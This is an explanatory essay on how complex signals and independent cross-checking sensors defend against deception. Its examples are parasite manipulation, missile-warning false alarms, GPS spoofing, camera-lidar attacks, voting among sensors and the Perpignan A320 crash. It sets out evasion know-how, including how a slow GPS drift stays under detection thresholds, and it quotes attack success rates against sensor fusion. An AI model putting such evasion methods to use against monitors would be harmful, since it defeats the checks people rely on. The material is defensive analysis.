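Del Giudice describes several ways a signal can be complex. In convergent signalling, a nerve cell receives several chemicals that alter one another's effects, so the message depends on their combination. In co-release, one nerve cell sends out more than one chemical. The roundworm *C. elegans* needs both serotonin and a small protein called NLP-3 for its full egg-laying behaviour. To control egg-laying, a parasite would have to supply both, perhaps in the right proportions and at the right times.

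Timing can matter even when there is only one chemical. The brain releases a hormone called GnRH in pulses, which stimulate the reproductive system, whereas a steady level of the same hormone suppresses it. The frequency of the pulses also affects which reproductive hormone the pituitary gland releases more of. A microbe that flooded its host with GnRH would therefore suppress the reproductive system. To imitate the pulses, a population of microbes would have to release the hormone together at the right intervals.

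Two parasites suggest that complexity might make a difference. Gammarids, which are small crustaceans, usually flee from disturbances, but certain parasitic worms make them swim towards the light, where birds can eat them. Researchers can reproduce the full set of changes by injecting serotonin alone. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that completes its life cycle in cats, makes rats lose their fear of cat smell. It increases dopamine in the brain, but increasing dopamine alone does not make rodents approach the smell and, if anything, seems to make them avoid it.

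The comparison is only suggestive, since the two cases involve different hosts, parasites and chemicals. *Toxoplasma* also succeeds however complex the rat's brain is. It releases an enzyme that makes infected nerve cells produce more dopamine, and in males it raises testosterone, which increases the chemical vasopressin in part of the brain. The rat's own cells then send the signals, so the senders are genuine but are responding to a false cause, as the officer in Hawaii was.

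A parasite can also make the right mixture itself. The jewel wasp injects a cockroach's brain with venom that contains dopamine and substances that act on two other signalling systems. The cockroach first grooms itself for about half an hour, then becomes sluggish and follows the wasp to its nest, where the wasp's young feed on it.

### How long it takes to break a complex code

Chastain, Antia and Bergstrom (2012), in *Defensive complexity in antagonistic coevolution*, used a mathematical model to study how quickly parasites could learn to exploit such signals. In the model, a "controller", such as an immune system, uses internal signals to respond to its surroundings. An "adversary", such as a population of microbes, can raise or lower any of these signals but has no information about what they do. It learns only through natural selection, as mutations that help it reproduce become more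 common.

The simplest version has two signals, and the adversary does best by lowering one and raising the other. Under a simple control system, each change helps the adversary by itself, so the first can spread through the population before the second appears. Under a complex control system, either change alone harms the adversary, and it benefits only from both together.

Let N be the size of the adversary's population, μ the chance of each mutation, and δ the loss of fitness (reproductive success) from making only one change. The expected number of generations is then approximately:

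Simple system: 1/(μ√N)

Complex system: (1/μ)e^((N − 1)δ)

The second formula applies to fairly small populations in which a single change does noticeable harm. Suppose that in a population of 500, each mutation has a one-in-a-million chance, one change alone lowers fitness by 1%, and both together raise it by 10%. The adversary then needs about 45,000 generations to exploit the simple system and about 147 million to exploit the complex one.

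Chastain and colleagues then proved a more general result. They constructed a system of n signals in which the adversary gains nothing until it has altered all of them. The logic the controller needs grows only in proportion to n, while the time the adversary needs grows exponentially, because helpful changes can no longer accumulate one at a time. If each mutation has a one-in-a-million chance per birth, two occur together once in a trillion births, and three once in a million trillion.

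Much of the protection therefore comes from making partial success useless to an attacker. If a thief could reset a lock with 24 two-way choices and see where each attempt went wrong, he would learn the whole sequence after at most 24 failures. The strong link prevents this by locking permanently at the first error.

The result can reverse, with the complex system falling sooner than the simple one, if the adversary's population is large enough to produce the double mutation almost immediately. In the example, that happens above roughly 64 billion microbes. A revised version of the paper, *Defensive complexity and the phylogenetic conservation of immune control* (Chastain, Antia and Bergstrom, 2018), argues that even large populations with high mutation rates struggle when they need many changes at once, because they have too few members to explore every route. Neither version covers an attacker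 who can study the design, work out which signals to change, and make all the changes at the first attempt.

### Two signals for a T cell

T cells are white blood cells that direct immune responses and kill infected cells. In the standard account, a T cell needs two signals to become active for the first time. The first comes when its receptor binds to a protein fragment displayed on another cell's surface. The second, called co-stimulation, comes from other molecules on the displaying cell, which makes more of them when it detects signs of infection or injury.

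The first signal identifies a target, and the second indicates that something is wrong. A T cell that receives the first without the second often becomes unresponsive, somewhat like a strong link that locks after an error. This helps protect healthy tissue, because some T cells have receptors that bind to fragments of the body's own proteins.

Immunologists usually explain the rule as a way to avoid such mistaken attacks, which can happen without a parasite forging anything. The two signals are also less independent than they may seem, because they generally come from the same displaying cell. A microbe that took control of that cell could in principle interfere with both.

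### Other explanations for complex signals

Nobody has shown that parasites caused animals' signals to become complex. Del Giudice calls this part of his article exploratory and says he aims to find promising candidates for further study. Most of the features he discusses have other possible benefits. Pulses may resist random noise better than gradual changes, carry more information and use less energy. Releasing several chemicals together allows finer control over how strongly and quickly a cell responds. A large variety of signals may provide redundancy. Any of these benefits could have produced the same features without any manipulation by parasites.

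Chastain and colleagues offer indirect evidence from the immune system. Many of the chemical signals that coordinate immune responses are similar in mice and humans, whereas other immune genes, including those for antibodies, have changed quickly. Their model predicts this because parasites that cannot break the control system put little pressure on it to change.

They consider and reject two other explanations. The first is that the control system is so intricate that almost any change would break it, but they argue that such a fragile system should not cope as well as it does with most infections. The second is that too little time has passed for the signals to diverge, but other immune genes have diverged over the same period. Their argument against the first is weaker, because a control system could work well against infections and still be difficult to alter without damage. The similarity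 between mice and humans therefore does not settle the question.

Del Giudice acknowledges that complexity creates new weak spots. Each additional chemical or receptor can fail, suffer a harmful mutation or interfere with another pathway, and a small local failure may spread through a system with many interacting parts. Signals that are hard to imitate may also leave an animal more exposed to parasites that change what its cells produce. One virus makes infected caterpillars climb high before they die and burst, which scatters virus particles over the ground below. It does this by making the caterpillar's cells produce an enzyme that disables the hormone controlling when the caterpillar climbs and when it comes down, and it does not imitate any of the caterpillar's signals.

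## Checking sensors against one another

A strong link compares each signal with a pattern that engineers chose. When several sensors observe the same event, physical laws already connect their readings, so a controller can check one against another. Suppose the dam's reservoir covers two square kilometres, the gate is shut, and the gauge shows the water rising by a metre in an hour. Two million cubic metres must have flowed in during that hour, or about 556 cubic metres per second. If a flow meter upstream shows only 40, at least one instrument is wrong. Someone who wants to fake a flood has to falsify both readings and keep them consistent for as long as the deception lasts.

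Instruments that rely on different physical effects are less likely to share a weakness. Two identical gauges side by side would give weaker protection, because ice could jam both at the same wrong level.

### Infrared satellites and ground radar

The American missile warning system uses this kind of check, which officials call dual phenomenology. Two sensors that respond to different physical phenomena must both detect an attack. Satellites detect the infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor, and ground radars track the missile itself. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, called dual phenomenology a fundamental design feature and an important cross-check on ambiguous data.

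The detections should also come in a particular order. The satellites should see any launch shortly after it happens. Certain radars should pick up a submarine-launched missile within minutes, and others should pick up an intercontinental missile several minutes later. A satellite detection therefore indicates roughly where and when a radar should find something. If the radar finds nothing, the satellite detection may have been false.

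Waiting for radar confirmation takes time. An intercontinental missile arrives about 30 minutes after launch, and a submarine-launched missile can arrive sooner and destroy many of the radars and command posts.

The check also cannot show why somebody launched a rocket. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the possible paths of one appeared to reach the United States. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket and apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) says the radar's operators had probably not received the notice. A second sensor would have confirmed only that the rocket was there.

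### How officers assess a detection

In 1980 the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to four command posts. One belonged to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for warning of an attack. The others were a centre in the Pentagon, its reserve in Maryland and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD also analysed the data from all the sensors and sent its results to the other three posts, so duty officers there could compare two displays of submarine-launched missiles, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD.

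If the data suggested a threat or were ambiguous, the four posts held a conference. If NORAD's commander decided that a threat was possible, a second conference brought in more senior officers, who could order the first steps to protect American forces. A third kind of conference would have included the president.

From January 1979 to June 1980 the posts held 3,703 routine conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater counted only four conferences at the second level and none at the third. Two of the four followed detections of real objects, the Soviet training missiles and an old rocket body falling out of orbit, and the other two began in NORAD's computers.

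*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a more recent American procedure, set out in a 2011 military instruction that a newer one may have replaced. The instruction separates detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or the glare of the sun, discrimination means deciding whether the launch threatens American interests, and notification means telling the command centres. It defines warning coverage as the ability to detect long-range missiles with both infrared and radar. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but cannot reduce it to zero.

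For shorter-range missiles in a war zone, the same instruction puts speed ahead of certainty, because troops may have little time to take cover. Commanders there accept more false reports because a soldier who takes cover unnecessarily loses a few minutes, whereas a mistaken nuclear response would be irreversible.

### Attacks that existed only on a screen

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Its staff had been testing the computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated missiles somehow entered the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The attack also appeared at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, without him aboard.

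The president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone that 250 missiles had been launched, and then that the number was 2,200. According to his former staff member Robert Gates, Brzezinski was one minute from calling the president when he heard that other warning systems had reported no launches.

The display probably looked convincing, since the software was designed to imitate an attack. The agreement between three command posts was not evidence of a real one, because the false missiles on all three sets of screens came from NORAD's computers, and only the sensors could contradict the screens. NORAD later built a separate test facility to keep simulated attack data out of the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

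Early on June 3, 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 of them 18 seconds later. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported detecting nothing. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon's screen later showed 200 submarine-launched missiles.

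Investigators traced the fault to a chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other posts. To check the lines, NORAD constantly sent a message formatted like an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some zeros to twos. The chip cost 46 cents, but the repairs, including changes to test procedures and facilities, cost more than $16 million, as GAO later testified.

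Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were false. They gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The last two reasons were available only because the chip failed at random. An attacker who controlled the same equipment could have sent every post the same plausible data, and the officers would have had to rely on the sensors alone.

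Even with all three clues, the alert lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a second-level conference partly to end the incident, but that conference had its own automatic steps. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), an article on a website about Russian nuclear forces, argues that officers gave too much weight to the display when the sensors showed nothing. It cites what happened three days later, when NORAD had put its computers back into the same arrangement to reproduce the fault. False missiles appeared, and the Strategic Air Command started its engines again. The command kept the alert going for 13 minutes after the conference ended, although false readings continued for most of that time.

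Hart and Goldwater defended the first alert as prudent, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape. The alert was also easy to reverse, since the crews could shut down their engines again. The rules at the time required the duty officer to alert them on any sign of attack, which is a 1-of-2 rule. After the June incidents, new instructions required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. NORAD also changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report, and installed a screen that showed what it was sending to the other posts.

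The senators also suggested that an enemy might feed false data into the system before a real attack, so that officers would still be searching for the fault when the missiles came. Cross-checking would expose the false data, but the officers might then doubt the true data that followed.

### Sunlight and a satellite in 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's warning satellites reported several missiles coming from the United States. A computer had interpreted the satellite data and automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command. The crew found no fault in the equipment or software. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, could also see the satellites' visual picture, which did not confirm a launch. He reported the alarm as false. According to Podvig, he also reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more missiles, and knew that the system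 was new and unreliable.

The picture came from the same satellites that supplied the computer's data, so it could reveal an error in the software's interpretation but gave only limited protection against a fault in the sensor itself. Ground radar was more independent. It would have picked up real missiles a few minutes later, and it showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today.

A Soviet commission found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Arms Control Wonk (2008) attributes the alarm to sunlight that reflected towards the satellite like light off a mirror. Such a reflection does not affect radar, and a second satellite in a different position probably would not have seen it either. The American instruction that Hayes studied requires two infrared views from different angles for its highest rating of regional coverage. Two infrared satellites could still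 mistake the same real source of heat for a missile.

Podvig thinks popular accounts exaggerate how close the incident came to nuclear war. Several command centres stood between Petrov and anyone who could order a response. Even if the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would at most have issued a preliminary command, which allows a launch order to reach the missiles but does not launch them. Soviet commanders expected to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before sending the launch order. An explosion is much harder to fake than a missile on a screen, but waiting for one means accepting the first damage of a real attack.

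Radar stations also caused false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar unit showed the system to a visiting official by running its computer in training mode, without telling his superiors. Every higher command centre received a warning of a missile attack from China. Officers cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed.

### What happens when one model merges the feeds

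China now has both infrared satellites and large warning radars, so it could apply dual phenomenology. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, Richter and Tom (2026) judge that it probably does not. They cite Chinese researchers' interest in sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one result, often using AI. Some of these researchers hope that AI will separate real alarms from false ones without slowing the response.

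Sensor fusion can average out noise, keep working after one sensor fails, and identify a missile sooner. But a fused result may no longer show which sensors support it, and strong evidence from one sensor can outweigh the absence of evidence from another.

Suppose a program calculates that a satellite detection multiplies the odds of an attack by 10,000 and that an empty radar screen divides them by 100. If the odds before either reading were 1 to 10, as they might be in a severe crisis, the combined odds are 10 to 1, and the program reports a 91% probability of attack. A rule that required both sensors to confirm the attack would have prevented the system from acting, because the radar showed nothing. The program's arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 10,000 depends on how often satellites have given false alarms in the past. The figure no longer holds if someone has found a way to deceive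 the satellites or if they are exposed to a new kind of glare.

The merging software is also a shared point of failure. If one model reads both feeds, an error in its training or a successful break-in can corrupt its interpretation of both, even when the satellites and radars work perfectly. NORAD's chip failed after the data from many sensors had been combined, and officers could recognise the error because they still had separate sensor displays. The article on the June 1980 alarms adds that if an AI system had generated the display, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached its result.

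In 2024, the Chinese and American presidents both affirmed that a person should remain involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a person who sees only the combined result from several sensors has nothing to compare it with.

Richter and Tom's evidence is indirect. Much of it comes from technical papers, including studies by people at a Chinese missile test site, and such papers show what researchers are working on but not what rules commanders follow. Richter and Tom acknowledge that secrecy makes high confidence impossible and that fusion does not rule out dual phenomenology. Signs of a safeguard would include China treating the fused result as advice only or running a separate algorithm for each type of sensor, but few such signs have appeared so far. The two also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose writers worried mainly about missing real threats,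 an emphasis American military analysts did not share.

### Satellite position against inertial motion

A satellite navigation receiver, such as a GPS receiver, calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals. A spoofer can broadcast imitation signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. Many vehicles also carry an inertial unit, which uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to measure changes in speed and direction. The unit needs no outside signal, so a false broadcast cannot change its measurements.

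Suppose a car is travelling east at 20 metres per second. Its navigation computer takes the last estimated position, adds the motion that the inertial unit measured, and predicts that the car will be 20 metres further east after one second. The satellite receiver then gives a position 27 metres further east. The 7-metre difference is the residual.

Some difference between the prediction and the satellite position is normal. Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical error) of 3 metres, and the satellite position one of 4 metres. If the errors are independent, the residual has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres, so a residual of 7 metres is unremarkable. If the computer checked every second, chance errors would set off an alarm about ten times an hour with a threshold of 15 metres (three standard deviations), and about once every 20 days with a threshold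 of 25 metres. If a spoofer suddenly moved the satellite position by 60 metres, the residual would almost certainly exceed either threshold.

When the residual is below the threshold, the computer uses the satellite position to correct its own estimate, which is necessary because inertial errors accumulate. An accelerometer that reads too high by 0.002 metres per second squared causes a position error of less than a metre after 30 seconds, but 360 metres after ten minutes. The size of the correction depends on the expected error of each source. With the errors above, the best correction moves the estimate 3²/5² = 36% of the way towards the satellite position.

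This correction makes a slow drift hard to detect. Suppose the false position moves away from the true one by half a metre every second. The computer moves its estimate after it, so the next prediction starts from a position that is already slightly wrong. The average residual, r, grows only until each correction matches the new drift:

0.36r = 0.5, so r = 1.4 metres

It then stays there, far below the 25-metre threshold. After ten minutes the estimated position is almost 300 metres wrong, yet no single comparison has exceeded the threshold. A sudden jump is easier to detect because it produces a large difference before the computer can adjust its estimate.

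A better detector would average many residuals, since chance errors tend to cancel out and a drift does not. In this example, the average would reach five standard deviations after 324 checks, or about five and a half minutes. By then the false position would be 162 metres from the true one. Real errors may last longer than a second, for instance when buildings reflect satellite signals, and the detector would then need more time. The computer could instead ignore the satellites for ten minutes and compare the two positions at the end, but the faulty accelerometer's error of 360 metres could hide the whole drift. A more accurate inertial unit allows a longer comparison, which makes a slow deception easier to detect.

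*Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (Bhatti and Humphreys, 2017) describes a test in which the researchers took control of the course of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. They found that a false position could look like a slowly changing ocean current, which a ship's crew or autopilot would routinely correct for. They propose a detector that sets the interval between comparisons to limit the chance that a ship strays dangerously far before the alarm sounds.

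Self-driving cars can add a third source by matching laser measurements of their surroundings with a stored map. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested whether this protected a car's position estimate from false GPS signals. They used six recordings of real drives and a system that combined GPS, inertial and laser data. The system often resisted the false signals, but it became vulnerable when the other sources were less certain and the software gave more weight to GPS. With the most effective attack settings, at least 97% of attempts to send the car off the road succeeded, as did at least 91.3% of attempts to send it into oncoming traffic. When the researchers chose the settings in advance, the average success rate was still over 80%. The attacks were calculated on recorded data, not carried out on moving cars, but they show that a system can estimate the wrong position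 even when one of its sources is correct.

### When the true state is recoverable

A majority vote among 2f + 1 channels finds the true value if all of them report the same quantity, but sensors often measure different quantities, such as position and speed, that are connected over time. *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2014) gives the conditions under which a computer can still find the true state of such a system. Engineers call this secure state estimation.

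In the basic model, x(t) is a list of the quantities that describe the system at time t, and y(t) is the list of sensor readings:

x(t + 1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The matrix A describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, and C describes what each sensor measures. The term e(t) contains the attacker's changes, and is always zero for a sensor that hasn't been corrupted. The attacker can make up to f sensors report anything, but they must be the same sensors throughout.

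A computer that knows A and C can recover the starting state from T rounds of readings if, and only if, every list z that is not all zeros satisfies this condition:

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2f

Here T − 1 is an exponent, z is the difference between two possible starting states, and "supp" means the set of sensors whose readings that difference changes. The condition therefore requires any two possible starting states to produce different readings on at least 2f + 1 sensors at some point during the T rounds.

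The reason is similar to the argument about votes. Suppose two states differ on only 2f sensors. If the first state is true, the attacker can make half of those sensors report what the second state would produce. If the second is true, he can make the other half report what the first would produce. The computer receives identical readings in both cases, so it cannot tell which state is true. If the states differ on at least 2f + 1 sensors, at least one of the two explanations requires more than f corrupt sensors, so only one state fits.

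In other words, removing any 2f sensors must leave enough to determine the state. Suppose a train moves at constant speed and carries two position sensors and one speed sensor, and an attacker controls one of the three. The train has the 2f + 1 = 3 sensors a vote would need, but removing both position sensors leaves only the speed sensor, which can't determine where the train is. If one position sensor always reads 100 metres ahead of the other, both agree with the speed sensor and nobody can tell which is wrong. Three position sensors would solve the problem, because any one of them can determine both position and speed from two readings.

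The speed sensor still helps against some false readings. If one position sensor's readings start to drift away from the other's, only one of the two will match the measured speed. If at most one sensor is corrupt, the computer can then identify the corrupt one.

Even when the condition holds, finding the corrupt sensors can take a lot of computing. If ten of 40 sensors are corrupt, there are about 848 million possible groups of ten to test. Fawzi and colleagues proposed a faster method from signal processing, but it does not succeed in every case the theorem allows.

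The theorem in this form assumes exact readings and a perfect description of how the system changes. Real sensors are noisy, so an attacker can falsify readings by small amounts that stay within the normal error, as with the slow drift in the navigation example. A common-cause failure can also corrupt more than f sensors, as has happened when aircraft sensors agreed on a wrong value.

### Cameras and lidar in self-driving cars

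A self-driving car must detect obstacles as well as determine its position. Many designs combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance by timing reflections of laser light. An attack that causes false readings in one of these sensors does not necessarily affect the other.

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that earlier lidar attacks, which had worked on software that used lidar alone, could not disrupt software that also used a camera, because the false data contradicted the camera's picture. The researchers then designed false lidar data to match what the camera saw. All eight widely used perception programs they tested were significantly vulnerable, including those that combined both sensors, and existing defences did not detect the attack.

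An attacker may not need to falsify the data from either sensor. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes physical objects designed so that software using both sensors would fail to detect them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time across several types of object and methods of combining the sensor data. In a simulation with an industry-grade driving system, the car hit the object in every run. Cameras and lidar respond to different physical effects, as warning satellites and radar do, but here the shape of one object influenced both readings. The readings also had to be interpreted by trained software.

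A system can also combine sensors without requiring them to agree. If a car brakes only when both the camera and the lidar detect an obstacle, an attacker can prevent it from braking by hiding a real obstacle from either one. Slowing down is often a safer response to disagreement than ignoring it, though braking hard on a motorway can also cause a crash.

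## What makes confirmations independent

If one object can fool a camera and a lidar together, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations. How much weaker depends on whether the system is guarding against accidental errors or deliberate attacks.

A dam's channels can be independent against accidental failure but not against attack, or the reverse. If separate agencies run two river gauges, an attacker has to break into two networks, but one hard frost can jam both gauges. Two gauges that work on different principles may hardly ever fail together by chance, but if they share a cable, an intruder can alter both readings through it. People can also share a weakness, such as two signers relying on the same screen.

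### One cause behind three confirmations

Three channels that each confirm falsely with probability 0.01 will all do so at once with probability 0.000001, provided their errors are independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of each channel's false confirmations come from a cause that affects all three together. Safety engineers call this fraction the beta factor, β. They use it to split each channel's error rate p into a shared part, βp, and a separate part, (1 − β)p. Here the shared part is 0.001 and the separate part is 0.009. A 3-of-3 system acts falsely if the shared cause occurs or if all three channels happen to err separately:

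P(false action) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³ = 0.001 + 0.000000729 ≈ 0.001

The shared cause raises the probability of a false action from one in a million to about one in a thousand. A controller that decides every hour would then act falsely about nine times a year instead of once a century.

The same method works for missed actions. If a tenth of the failures to confirm also have a shared cause, the earlier figures for three channels change as follows:

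| Rule | False action, independent errors | False action, β = 0.1 | Missed action, independent errors | Missed action, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 0.0297 | 0.0277 | 0.000125 | 0.0051 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.000298 | 0.00124 | 0.00725 | 0.0109 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.1426 | 0.1334 |

Each rule's performance worsens most on the kind of error it used to prevent best. A 1-of-3 system now misses about 41 times as many actions. It takes slightly fewer false actions, because some errors that used to occur separately now coincide.

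Adding channels helps little. A system that required ten confirmations instead of three would still act falsely about once in a thousand decisions, because the shared cause would affect all ten. Reducing β from 10% to 1% would cut the risk to about one in ten thousand. Engineers try to reduce β by putting sensors in different places, giving them separate power supplies, buying them from different makers and having different people maintain them.

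The value of β is uncertain. Shared failures are usually too rare at any one plant to measure, so engineers often estimate β from checklists that credit a design for separation and variety. In the basic method, they also assume that a shared cause affects every channel, although a real one may affect only two out of three. Like other failure rates, β can't be used to predict what an attacker will do.

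### Programs that different people wrote

Buying from different makers helps only if their products do not share the same mistakes. Software is a particular concern because a mistake in a program is present in every copy from the start, whereas hardware parts wear out at different times. Three computers running identical code will all give the same wrong answer to an input that triggers the mistake.

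N-version programming, which dates from 1978, is an attempt to solve this problem. Several programmers or teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system accepts the majority's answer. The method was long used mostly in safety-critical systems because N versions cost about N times as much as one, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Interest has revived now that language models can write programs cheaply, although models may share mistakes too.

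Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification. Each version went through one million automated tests, according to Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software.

The test compares the number of joint failures with the number expected by chance. Suppose each of the 27 versions failed on one test in 10,000. If failures were independent, each pair of versions would fail together on one test in 100 million, so the 351 possible pairs would produce three or four joint failures in a million tests.

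*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that the software versions were individually very reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Ganssle adds that many versions failed in exactly the same way on the same data. This matters because two identical wrong answers may win a vote that could have exposed them if they had differed.

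Programmers who never speak to one another can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose 10% of inputs are difficult, and each program fails on 10% of those and no others, which is 1% of all inputs. On a difficult input, two programs both fail with probability 0.1² = 0.01, so they fail together on 0.1% of all inputs. That is ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

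More generally, let θ be the probability that a program fails on a given input. If the programs differ only by chance, then:

P(two programs both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence predicts only the first term. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Extra versions can still help when their failures are dependent. In the same example, at least two of three programs fail on 0.28% of inputs, so a 2-of-3 vote fails about 3.6 times less often than a single program. A designer who assumed independence would expect it to fail 34 times less often.

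Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work. Knight and Leveson's original conclusion applied only to the problem the programmers had solved. The experiment shows that separate authorship does not guarantee independence, but a different problem might produce more or fewer joint failures.

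Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that software versions fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. They also think the other arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs. If their failures are independent, both will fail on the same run about once in ten billion runs. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, testers would need about 30 billion runs without a joint failure.

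### Two frozen sensors near Perpignan

On November 27, 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The crew had been checking the aircraft's systems before a German airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. During level flight at about 32,000 feet, two sensors stuck in place for the rest of the flight, according to *Information Sheet I*, a summary by the BEA, France's accident investigators.

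The aircraft's three sensors were small vanes that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly covering the sensors. Water entered at least two of them and later froze inside, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

*Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) quotes the investigators' findings that the two vanes froze almost simultaneously, both at about four degrees, and that the monitoring system gave no warning. Four degrees was a normal angle for cruising flight, so both readings were plausible when the vanes froze. The readings continued to agree after they had become wrong.

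Near the end of the flight, the captain slowed the aircraft to check its automatic protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The protection should have stopped the angle of attack from rising too far, but it never activated because the frozen sensors still showed a cruising angle. The crew waited for it to activate while the speed fell to 99 knots at about 2,900 feet. The third sensor, still working, then triggered a stall warning. The crew lost control, and the recording ended 62 seconds after the warning began.

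In *Airbus crash/training flight* (2010), a pilots' forum discussion, a pilot quoted the official report's description of the voting system. The system can reject a source that differs from the other two, so two frozen sensors that agree can outvote a working one. Pilots cannot see the system reject a source. According to the findings Albright quotes, the blocked pair disabled the protection, but those findings do not show whether the computers had rejected the third sensor.

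Other evidence could have revealed the problem. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The two results differed enough to trigger a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it. The displayed speed limits were too low because they depended on the blocked sensors. The crew's written programme listed minimum speeds that did not depend on the sensors, but nobody read them out before the check. The investigators blamed the accident on the decision to improvise the check at a low height as well as on the blocked sensors.

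A later incident shows more clearly how a vote can reject a working sensor. On November 5, 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A321 stuck as it climbed over northern Spain. When the crew switched off the autopilot, the stuck sensors showed 4.5 degrees, above the 4.2-degree limit for that speed, so the stall protection pushed the nose down. The third sensor was correct, but the computer rejected its reading because the voting rule treated two similar values as correct, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*.

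The pilots had to hold the control stick about two-thirds of the way back to fly level, until they switched off the unit that supplied data from one of the stuck sensors. The computers had already rejected the third sensor's unit, so they changed to a mode without the stall protection, as *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* explains. Two wrong sensors can therefore cause a false action, as they did over Spain, or a missed one, as they did near Perpignan.

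A 2-of-3 vote can withstand only one wrong channel, so no change to the counting could have corrected two wrong channels that agreed. Regulators instead addressed the sensors and the way computers monitor them. *AD 2015-0087* (2015), a directive from the European aviation safety agency (EASA), dealt with replacing the sensors. A US Department of Transportation rule required new flight-control computers that better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. A reading that stays constant while the aircraft's speed and pitch change can reveal a frozen vane.

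### The fewest domains an attacker must corrupt

An attacker can look for the weakness that the most channels share, rather than wait for a maintenance mistake to affect several of them. Pandey and colleagues therefore measure independence by the smallest number of control domains the attacker would have to corrupt.

Governments and international bodies use sanctions lists to name people and companies under sanctions. Suppose a company's payment software checks three of these lists before it pays a supplier. The supplier is on all three, and an attacker wants to remove it so that the payment goes through. List A's publisher decided on its own to include the supplier, while lists B and C copy the entry from A.

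| List | Source of the entry | Domains that can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Its own decision | A |
| B | Copied from A | A or B |
| C | Copied from A | A or C |

If the attacker corrupts B or C, he removes one entry, but if he corrupts A, he removes all three, so the three lists count as only one independent confirmation.

Pandey and colleagues call each source's statement an attestation. For attestation i, the dependency set Dᵢ contains every control domain that could remove it by itself. If X is a set of domains that the attacker corrupts, the count m is:

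m = the smallest |X| such that X contains at least one member of every Dᵢ

Mathematicians call such an X a minimum hitting set. In the example, the dependency sets are {A}, {A, B} and {A, C}. Domain A belongs to all three, so m = 1. If the publisher of list C had investigated the supplier for itself, its dependency set would be {C}. The attacker would then need to corrupt both A and C, so m would be 2. At least one attestation always survives if the attacker corrupts fewer than m domains.

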